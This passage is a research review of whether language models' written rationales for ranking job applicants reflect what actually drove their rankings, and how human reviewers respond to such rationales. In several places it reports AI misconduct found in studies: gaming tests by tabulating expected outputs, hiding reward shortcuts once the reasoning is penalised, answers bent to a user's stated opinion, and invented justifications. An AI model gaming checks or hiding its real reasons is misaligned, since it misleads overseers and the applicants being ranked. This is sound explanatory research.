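Although the odds ratio is 3.57, the difference between 25 and 7 is only 18 items, or just under 5% of the roughly 380 usable ones. In most items, the named fact had no more effect than an irrelevant sentence. This may understate how much the reasons mattered, because a candidate can have several shortcomings and fixing one may not be enough. The added fact can also count against the candidate, for example if the new date shows that the director died earlier than the other one, whereas adding intensive-care experience to a nurse's application should only help.

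Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect for the candidate the model had not mentioned. If a model really selects for a fact, adding that fact should help any candidate whose profile lacks it, not only the one the model criticised. With four candidates, the result was 17 to 6, which is not significant after the correction. With six candidates, it was 22 to 5, which remains significant, but only because of Mistral. Without that model, p rises to 0.30. Neither set shows a reliable effect for both the criticised candidate and the unmentioned one. The three other models show no reliable effect for either, although their set may have been too small to reveal one.

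The strongest result is unrelated to what the model said was missing. With six candidates, adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate's profile changed the choice in 36 items where adding the same sentence to the unmentioned candidate's profile did not. The reverse was true in 9 items. A likely explanation is that models tend to name the runner-up as the candidate they rejected. Before any edit, the rejected candidate had an average probability of 0.140 and the unmentioned one 0.060, so a smaller change could make the rejected candidate the winner. Rastogi could test this explanation properly on only one model, and the result was inconclusive.

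An auditor who adds the missing qualification to C's application and sees C overtake B could therefore wrongly conclude that the stated reason was decisive. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about C's journey to work, might have had the same effect, particularly if B and C were close to begin with. The auditor can check this by testing such a sentence as a control.

### Why the original cause is still unknown

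Rastogi concludes that it remains unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. One difficulty is that the relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in other ways. Relevant sentences mentioned another candidate in 28.0% of items, and irrelevant ones in 4.3%. This doesn't seem to explain the main result, which became stronger (19 to 4) when neither sentence mentioned another candidate. The sentences also differed in how naturally they read, which is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the third of items where they were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant, even before correction (p = 0.099).

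Another difficulty is that the model makes a new decision when given the edited profile. It may choose the edited candidate because the new sentence stands out, or because it favours profiles that state dates and family relations, regardless of what produced its first choice.

Even a clean result would leave some doubt, because intensive-care experience would probably raise any nurse's rank, whether or not its absence was why the model placed C third. A useful further control would add a different relevant qualification that the model had not named. If C rose just as far, the lack of intensive-care experience would explain the ranking no better than the lack of other desirable qualifications.

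The findings also depend on how the researcher measures a choice. Rastogi's first program for reading the answers recorded the rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. If that error had remained, six of the twelve comparisons would have been statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, instead of four.

The probabilities that the models gave each candidate did not always match their written choices. In the film example, the probability of *The Hole in the Wall* rose from 0.055 to 0.079 with the relevant sentence and to 0.089 with the irrelevant one, yet only the relevant sentence changed the written answer. Across the study, the probabilities suggested that the named fact had an effect, but they often contradicted the written choices about location. None of the three explanations Rastogi tested accounted for the disagreement.

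### Asking models what would change their own decisions

Rastogi's models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may describe their own decisions better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. It then made a small edit intended to reverse its answer and classified the edited text from scratch. The share of edits that reversed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

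In one version of the prompt, the model had to identify the main reasons for its original answer and then edit those parts of the text. Asking for reasons made the explanations more plausible, because the edits more closely matched the passages that people had marked as evidence, but less faithful, because the edits reversed the model's answer less often.

Film reviews may be an easy case, because replacing "terrible" with "great" reverses most judgements. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on decisions that depended on a few numbers or categories. The models had to predict, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, or whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its size and rooms. Because there were so few features, the researchers could run every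 combination and find exactly where each model's answer changed.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for any change that would reverse the decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To raise a house's value above $1.5 million, o3 set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Most of the failed changes were too small.

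Telling C, after a rejection, that 30 more years of experience would have secured an interview would be the equivalent of o3's answer. The statement is true but explains almost nothing. A more precise claim, such as "one more year would have been enough", sounds more useful but is more likely to be false. Rejection for a missing licence is closer to the film review case, because the reason is a single item that is either in the text or not.

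Explanations can still contain information about how a model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's decisions more accurately, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, when they were given its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not clearly more faithful, so the trend that Kalyvas and colleagues measured may not continue up to frontier models. But an explanation can help readers predict a model's decisions without stating what determined any particular one.

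### When the written reasoning constrains the answer

Researchers can test whether a fact about a candidate affects a model's answer by changing that fact in the application. When the model writes its reasoning before its answer, they can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In studies from 2026, the written reasoning constrained the answer more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

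In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the result. The table gives the percentage of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer.

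| Task | Gemma 9B | Llama 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| Hard reasoning problems | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

Gemma answered 86.5% of the school mathematics questions correctly before tampering, but only 57.9% of the hard reasoning problems. In school mathematics, it usually continued as if the error were not there. To rule out the kind of error as the explanation, Jia and Mu also altered numbers in hard arithmetic problems, and Gemma then followed the error 64.5% of the time. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained specifically to reason, followed errors much less often and did not show the same steady rise.

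The rates for the hard problems are probably too high. Two people reviewed a sample of these problems and thought the model had ignored the error in 40% of the cases labelled as following it. Their labels for a random sample gave rates of 0%, 15% and 24% for the three tasks, a weaker trend in the same direction.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found similar evidence in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the final answer while the model was still reasoning. On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, well before an LLM reading the model's reasoning could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's and the LLM's predictions improved at more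 similar rates, which suggests that the models were still working out the answer. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high shortened it by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before their written reasoning ends, and that the remaining steps don't change the answer's probability. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can lean towards a decision before it writes anything. A probe of the model's activations could predict whether it would use an external tool, in some cases before the first word of reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to reverse the decision, it changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test.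 The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

Much routine screening is probably easy for a current model. If E has no nursing registration and the job requires one, the model may settle on rejection before it writes the trace, which would then have no effect on the result. The trace is more likely to affect the result when the model has to choose between B and C. However, none of these experiments used job applications, and choosing between two good nurses is hard in a different way from a long calculation, because there may be no right answer.

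A trace can give the right reason for a choice even if it had no effect on that choice. E's registration may really be missing, and that may have decided the outcome, even if the model didn't need to write it down. But an employer that reads hundreds of sensible reasons for routine rejections learns little about how the model reached them, and even less about how it will decide close cases.

### The reply that people also invent reasons

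Defenders of written rationales can point out that recruiters don't always know why they prefer one applicant either. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

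Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers counted every later sign of detection. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, they noticed at most 27% at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the swapped-in face had, while a few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

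Some participants may notice more than they report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a later study, reports evidence of this in people's pupil measurements and behaviour. Judging faces also has little in common with hiring, where a recruiter has stated criteria and can reread the application. But the effect also occurs with written text. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI-written answers, and the page where they explained their choice sometimes showed the answer they had rejected instead. They missed 91% of these swaps.

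Wu also told fifteen LLM judges, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other answer. Nine accepted this in no more than 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The conversation still contained each model's earlier choice and the reasons it had written. When the earlier turn contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. For some models, then, the original rationale helps keep later explanations consistent, whether or not it was faithful. A hospital that asks its model months later about C should include the original record in the prompt.

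Models also explain choices that were made at random. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers used random sampling to pick one of several options for a model and put the result into the conversation. The model later preferred that option in about 99% of cases, and it produced reasons to fit the option. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the model reported the supplied reason.

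The evidence on humans is a good reason not to assume that a recruiter's account would be more reliable than a model's, but it doesn't make the model's account more reliable. Employers can also test a model in ways that would not work on a person. The hospital can change one line of C's application and repeat the decision hundreds of times, because the model will not remember the earlier versions, whereas a recruiter would recognise the application the second time.

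## Procedures that make the ranking depend on the written reasons

In most of the studies so far, the model could write one set of reasons and rank candidates on another. Some procedures are meant to prevent this by changing how the model decides, so that the ranking has to follow from the written reasons. Several of them made models' reasons more faithful in tests on summaries and multiple-choice questions, but none of those tests involved ranking job applicants. Even a ranking that depends entirely on the written reasons can be unfair, because the reasons can be biased.

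### Scorecards

The simplest of these procedures is a scorecard. The model marks each candidate on fixed criteria, and a program multiplies the marks by set weights and adds them up. In this invented scorecard, the hospital marks B and C from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | Weight | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Certification | 0.3 | 5 | 3 |
| References | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 4.1 | 4.2 |

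On these marks, C overtakes B. If the model had given C a 4 for experience, C's total would be 3.7 and B would stay ahead. B would also lead, by 4.2 to 4.0, if experience and certification each had a weight of 0.4.

The program calculates the total from the marks alone, so anyone with the scorecard can check this arithmetic, and B can see that C's mark for experience decided the order. But the scorecard doesn't show why C got a 5 for experience. If C's name or confident writing style added a point to that mark, the total would rise by 0.5, five times the gap between the two candidates.

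A scorecard therefore doesn't settle whether the written reason for each mark is faithful. But it makes this easier to test, because the hospital can rerun C's application under another name and see which mark changes, if any.

### Recording the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues tested a stricter procedure, in which the model must record its evidence before it gives any marks. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, the same LLM had written both summaries, so neither should have been clearly better. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

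The judges worked under three protocols:

- Verdict first: the judge picks the better summary and then explains the choice in two to four sentences.
- Criteria first: the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing.
- Locked evidence: the judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations to support them, but no verdict. It can't change the notes afterwards. It then uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, and the scores decide the order.

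With locked evidence, the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, depending on the model, which is close to the human annotators' rate. They called 71% to 84% ties with criteria first and none with verdict first. They may have called no ties with verdict first only because they didn't have that option. Tapwal and colleagues write that the verdict-first protocol did not allow judges to abstain, although the prompt they print includes "Tie" as a possible answer.

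A judge that called everything a tie would also do well on near-identical pairs. The hospital needs a ranker that recognises ties but can still pick the better of two unequal nurses. The study doesn't compare the protocols on that ability. The judges almost always chose an LLM's summary over one from older software, but the paper doesn't state which protocol they used for that comparison.

In another test, the judges saw false labels stating which summary came from an LLM and which from older software. After the judges gave their verdicts, the researchers corrected the labels without changing the summaries. The judges then changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the two protocols without locking, and 5% to 22% with locking.

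Tapwal and colleagues also tried to sway the judges through style, either by padding one summary with redundant text or by making its tone more assertive without changing the facts. The table shows how far the verdicts shifted towards the altered summary, in percentage points.

| Protocol | Padded text | Confident text |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Criteria first | 9 to 14 | 8 to 14 |
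| Locked evidence | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

Criteria-first judging was the most easily swayed. The researchers suggest that criteria such as fluency reward assertive writing. Padding also helped summaries overall, even though conciseness was one of the criteria. An employer that only adds a list of criteria to its prompt could therefore make its ranker favor long, confident applications more.

### Problems with the label tests

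The study reports no confidence intervals. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on a percentage is about three points, so chance can't explain the gap between 76% and 22%. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences in the style tests.

A more serious problem concerns the main measure of whether labels swayed the judges. Tapwal and colleagues compare the verdicts with and without labels and calculate what share of the movement went in the direction the labels favoured:

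anchoring = shift towards the favoured summary / (shift towards the favoured summary + shift towards the other + shift towards ties)

In the verdict-first protocol, all five models scored 1.00 when the labels were true and about 0 when they were swapped. Judges that followed the labels should have scored high both times. The counts for one model, Gemma 2 9B, suggest another explanation. Each cell gives the number of verdicts for summary 1, for summary 2 and for a tie.

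| Protocol | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 |
| Criteria first | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 |
| Locked evidence | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 |

Summary 1 gained votes whichever label it carried. True labels favoured summary 1 and swapped labels favoured summary 2, so a judge that shifts towards summary 1 whenever it sees labels would score 1 with true labels and 0 with swapped labels. For three of the five models, the verdict-first counts were identical under true and swapped labels. Gemma's criteria-first counts were also almost identical under both.

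The labels clearly affected the judges when they shouldn't have, but the results don't show that the judges preferred whatever was labeled "LLM". The locked-evidence protocol does well whether or not they did, because its counts barely changed.

The label corrections are also hard to interpret. Under the verdict-first protocol, Mistral 7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs with true labels and all 1,000 with swapped labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the researchers corrected the labels. The content of the labels can't explain these changes. The model may have treated any correction as evidence that its first answer was wrong. A hospital could see the same behaviour if a reviewer corrected a trivial detail in C's file.

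The researchers also measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers and computed the distance between these lists on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 already means that two explanations have nothing in common. The reported distances of 0.75 to 0.81 are implausibly high for two explanations of the same choice. The distances in the style tests were 0.08 to 0.28, so the two sets may not use the same scale.

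The study also doesn't isolate the effect of locking. The protocol that used it also required quotations, numerical scores and a computed total, and any of these might have helped. The published criteria-first prompt requires the verdict before the explanation, so judges given that prompt may have written nothing about the criteria before choosing.

The printed locked-evidence prompt also contains the summaries and their labels, so only an instruction restricts the model to the notes, and a model can break it. A hospital could enforce the restriction by having a second model score the notes without seeing the application, although passing a score through text lowered accuracy in document ranking. The first model would still see the whole application, and if it left out C's intensive-care experience because of C's name, the second model could not correct the omission.

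### Removing what the rationale leaves out

Luo and colleagues keep the model's first explanation and change the question to fit it. Their method, called the removal wrapper, deletes every factor that the explanation didn't mention and has the model decide again. It has four steps:

1. A helper model lists the factors in the question.
2. The main model answers and explains its answer. The helper identifies the factors that the explanation credits.
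3. The helper deletes the other factors from the question.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, without seeing the original or its first answer. The user receives this second answer and its explanation.

In the nursing example that Luo and colleagues reproduce, GPT-3.5 favoured whichever candidate was a woman but never gave gender as a reason. If an explanation cited only problem-solving skills, the wrapper would delete both gender and age and query the model again about the two candidates' skills. If the explanation also cited age, as most did, age would stay. Nobody has to suspect gender bias in advance, because the wrapper deletes anything the explanation omits.

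To test the method, the researchers compared each factor's effect on the answer with how often explanations mentioned it. They measured the effect as the change in the model's distribution of answers when the factor changed. In the nursing example, swapping the genders raised the older candidate's share of choices from 26% to 70%, an effect of 0.44, but none of the explanations mentioned gender. If explanations are faithful, they should mention factors with larger effects more often, so the correlation between effect and mention rate should be close to 1.

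The table gives these correlations for two sets of questions. The first contained planted hints about the answer. The second, BBQ, is designed to bring out social stereotypes. In one example, the model must say which of two women at a conference knew her material, when one uses a wheelchair and the other is blonde. For comparison, the researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to ignore the hint or, on BBQ, to cite exactly the factors that affected its answer.

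| Questions | Model | Ordinary prompt | Added instruction | Removal wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hints | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Planted hints | Gemma 4 12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| BBQ | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| BBQ | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| BBQ | Gemma 4 12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The improvement was large for planted hints, but a hint is a separate sentence that a helper model can easily delete. On BBQ, which is closer to hiring, the intervals around the results overlap. The number of influential factors that explanations rarely mentioned fell from 12 to 6 for the larger Qwen model and from 19 to 10 for Gemma, but rose from 15 to 16 for the smaller Qwen model.

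Luo and colleagues trace that failure to inconsistent explanations. If a model mentions a factor in a share p of its explanations, the probability that one of two explanations mentions it and the other doesn't is 2p(1 − p). This probability averaged 11.4% for the smaller Qwen model, compared with 7.7% and 6.2% for the other two models. The wrapper therefore deleted different factors on different runs, and the new versions of the question introduced about as many unmentioned influences as the wrapper had removed.

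The wrapper also does not correct unsound rationales. If the model cites a missing certificate that had no effect on its decision, the certificate stays in the question and the false reason can stay in the explanation. Luo and colleagues therefore combined the wrapper with a method that splits a question into parts and answers each one separately. The combination reduced the number of cited factors that had little effect from 25 to 12 for the larger Qwen model, and the number of unmentioned influences from 15 to 6 for the smaller one.

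Deleting C's gender may not remove its influence, since membership of a women's nursing association could still reveal it. Pointwise ranking creates another problem because each applicant gets a separate rationale. If B's rationale mentions references and C's doesn't, the wrapper would delete references from C's application only, and the hospital would compare the two applicants on different information.

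It could instead delete a factor from every application if no rationale mentioned it. Even then, the ranking might no longer reflect relevant qualifications that the model had used but not mentioned. The study measures faithfulness, not whether the new answers are better.

### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

The wrapper leaves the model unchanged, but other researchers train models to write reasoning that discloses more. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case.

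Their training uses pairs of questions, one with a cue, such as the user's opinion about the answer, and one without. The model reasons about the version with the cue and answers it. A second model, the simulator, reads this reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to the version without the cue. If the prediction is correct, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

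In one question from the study, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned that this was minor and agreed with her. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally call this unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match her view. Its answer was the same as before, but her opinion's deciding role was now visible in the reasoning.

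On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, this training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not just learned to report an influence every time. The training also worked much better than instructions. On a set of exam questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 35 points higher after training than with the best reasoning-effort setting, and a large Qwen model scored 25 points higher than with the best prompt. One of the prompts tested described the faithfulness test in full.

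These results depend heavily on the kind of influence. Hase and Potts also tried more varied pairs of questions, such as asking about the least likely outcome instead of the most likely. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four question sets the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues did not carry over to these questions.

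The method also worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. The researchers used a score that combined how often the simulator caught a real influence with how often it correctly found none. Training raised this score from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one. This matters for rejected applicants, since their rationales are mostly about what counted against them. Training also usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points, which Hase and Potts expect developers could avoid by also rewarding correct answers.

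### Training the answer to use the reasoning

Jia and colleagues instead start from their distinction between information that reaches the answer through the written reasoning and information that reaches it directly. They reward only correct answers and change how the model learns from the reward. In their most consistent method, only the reasoning part of each response directly affects the update to the model. Another method stops the answer from drawing on the prompt while the update is computed.

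One task was to repair faulty computer programs. The reward depended on a few tests that the model could see, so the model could earn it by writing a table of the expected outputs instead of repairing the program. With ordinary training, the model did this often and almost never mentioned it in its reasoning. Three of the four new methods made the model mention the trick much more often, but it kept using the trick. Its programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

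A test on mathematics problems gave a similar result. Jia and colleagues trained a 7B model without hints and then tested it with wrong ones. Their method made the model no better at resisting these hints than ordinary training did. But when the model followed a hint, the hinted value appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time. Under ordinary training, such mentions became rarer as training went on. A hiring model trained this way might still favour women, but a reviewer would be more likely to discover this from the rationale.

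Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, also restrict the direct route when the model is in use. During training, they show it the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, the same reasoning with a misleading question, and the reasoning with the question removed. In each case, the model learns to give the answer that the reasoning supports. Then, when it answers a new question, they set the attention that the answer pays to the question to zero. (The answer options stay visible, and in true-or-false tasks so does the statement itself.)

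The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. *CASE* had the highest combined score on four measures of faithfulness in all 12 cases, on average 37% above the best competing method. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as that of the competing methods. One of the four measures is how often the answer changes when the reasoning is replaced with dots. For Llama 3.1 8B on easy science questions, the answer changed 4.2% of the time in the original model and 63.6% with *CASE*.

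Blocking attention accounts for most of this improvement. On the same questions, training alone raised the overall score from 0.17 to 0.22, blocking alone raised it to 0.63, and the two together raised it to 0.65. Part of the gain is almost automatic, because a model that can't attend to the question and has only dots in place of its reasoning can do little better than guess. The answer does depend more on the reasoning, but the score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true or complete.

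The block isn't complete either, because the model can still see the question while it writes its reasoning, and its internal representation of each word can carry information that the word doesn't express. If the hospital used this method, C's gender could affect the score through those representations even if the written reasoning never mentioned it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the block leaves this information in place. When they had the model answer from the text of its reasoning alone, both accuracy and faithfulness were lower.

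None of these methods ensures that the reasoning is fair. In the earlier loan example, a model treated the same income as suspicious for a white janitor and as a strength for a Black one. Race had affected how the model interpreted the income, and each decision could then have followed entirely from the written reasoning. Blocking a direct route from the application to the decision would not have removed the effect of race on that reasoning.

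### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also make reasoning less open. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with taking shortcuts to earn a reward became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

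If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Still, the evidence comes from one small run and its comparison, and the task was not ranking.

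This pressure had the opposite effect to the training by Hase and Potts, in which a model was rewarded for disclosing an influence and not penalized for having been influenced. A company that sells hiring software could unintentionally create similar pressure if it trained its ranker on reviewers' ratings of rationales and the reviewers marked down any that mentioned an applicant's gender or age. Because the reviewers see only the rationales, the ranker could raise its ratings equally well by no longer using those factors or by using them without mentioning them.

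## What a rationale changes for the people who review the ranking

Many employers have a person check an AI's recommendations before rejecting anyone. In most experiments, written reasons made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Supporters of rationales expect reviewers who read the reasons to correct bad rankings and accept good ones, but the reasons helped people catch errors mainly when those reasons were easy to check.

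The expectation has three parts that researchers can measure. The first is understanding, meaning whether reviewers can tell what a ranking is based on. The second is error detection, the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. The third is appropriate reliance, which means correcting wrong recommendations while still following right ones. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and reviewers follow a share f of its right recommendations and correct a share c of its wrong ones, then:

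accuracy = a · f + (1 − a) · c

Suppose the hospital's model is right about 80% of nursing applicants. A reviewer who corrects half of its errors but also overturns a fifth of its correct recommendations will be right 74% of the time, compared with 80% if they had accepted every recommendation.

### Biased recommendations without reasons

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Washington, is the best-known experiment on reviewers in hiring. It tested whether people would correct an AI that favoured one racial group. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had usable data from 528. Participants didn't need hiring experience, although TechRepublic called them recruiters in its headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

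Participants saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants first chose without AI, then did three more rounds with AI recommendations, shown as a green tick or a red cross for each candidate. The researchers simulated these recommendations to control how biased they were.

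Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to favour one group by two to one. For well-paid jobs, participants favoured the white candidates 49% of the time without AI. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on real language models, participants favoured the white candidates 75% of the time if the AI did too, and 25% of the time if the researchers reversed the bias. These figures were close to the AI's own rates. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were swayed in some conditions.

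A participant who accepted both white candidates and added one other counted as favouring the white group, and an unbiased participant would have favoured that group half the time. The 90% figure is therefore not the share of recommendations that people followed.

Participants read in the instructions that they might also see why the AI made a prediction, but the paper describes only ticks and crosses and reports no comparison with and without reasons. The experiment shows how strongly a bare recommendation can sway people, but not whether a rationale would have helped. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants had no obvious mistake to find in any one résumé. A rationale that left out race, as those in earlier hiring tests did, would not have revealed the bias either.

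### Whether reviewers understand the ranking better

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested how well 410 human resources managers in Germany understood a dashboard that ranked job applicants. The dashboard, recreated from a commercial one, gave each applicant a grade and a skill match. The top applicant had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the applicants below, and the dashboard didn't explain why. Every manager judged this version first, then one with an added explanation. The explanation listed important features of the applicants, described what would have changed the result, or stated the model's general criteria.

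All three explanations raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The managers also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about each version, such as whether the applicant in second place had more suitable skills. Stating the model's criteria lowered the average number of correct answers at every level of self-rated AI knowledge, for example from 2.68 to 2.20 in the middle group. Describing what would have changed the result lowered the average from 2.93 to 2.36 among managers who rated their knowledge as low, and made no significant difference to the others.

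Listing important features helped only the managers who rated their knowledge as high, whose score rose from 1.98 to 3.35. That group had started unusually low, so some of the rise may be a return to normal. The explanations were also short additions to a screen, not paragraphs written by an LLM. Still, the managers' ratings would have been a poor guide to which explanation to use, because they rated the criteria version more highly but understood it less well.

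### The same recommendation with and without reasons

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports the experiment closest to hiring. In it, 752 online participants acted as hiring managers and predicted whether each applicant should be hired. The correct answers came from a formula that combined ratings for education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on personality fit. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the education and experience ratings. Participants saw the same two ratings for the first 20 applicants. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

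Participants decided once alone and again after seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw brief reasoning, and a third saw longer reasoning. In the second phase, when participants knew more than the AI, their final decisions agreed with it 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with longer reasoning. Information about personality fit raised accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with longer reasoning. The gains may have been smaller with reasoning partly because it had already modestly improved accuracy in the first phase.

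A hospital reviewer might know that C did well on a placement there, which the application doesn't mention. A fluent account of C's weaknesses could lead the reviewer to give that knowledge too little weight, even if every sentence in the account is true. Asking reviewers to decide first, a common safeguard, did not prevent this in the experiment.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on real screening decisions. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals without AI, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding a rationale made evaluators follow the recommendation more often but did not improve their decisions.

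A newer version of the study, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is less favourable to rationales. Recommendations alone improved decisions compared with no AI, but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who read rationales were more likely to reject proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. If hiring works the same way, rationales could do the most harm to good applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

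Explanations can still help on average if the AI is usually right. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students advice from GPT-4o on which drug to prescribe. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, and the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without it. Compared with advice alone, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, for an average gain of 3.3 points.

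If those two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. But almost anything that made the students follow a better-informed adviser would have raised their average. The explanations did not help them recognise bad advice, and made them more confident even when the advice was wrong. The harm was greater when the AI gave probabilities for its top two choices (6.6 points) than when it gave a single recommendation (3.1 points). Competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, whom an employer might expect to be its best reviewers, lost the most from explanations of wrong advice (12.4 points).

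### Reasons that people can check

Written reasons had their clearest success in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 answered six out of ten correctly. Each participant saw the AI's answer either alone or with one kind of support.

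| Support | Followed a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
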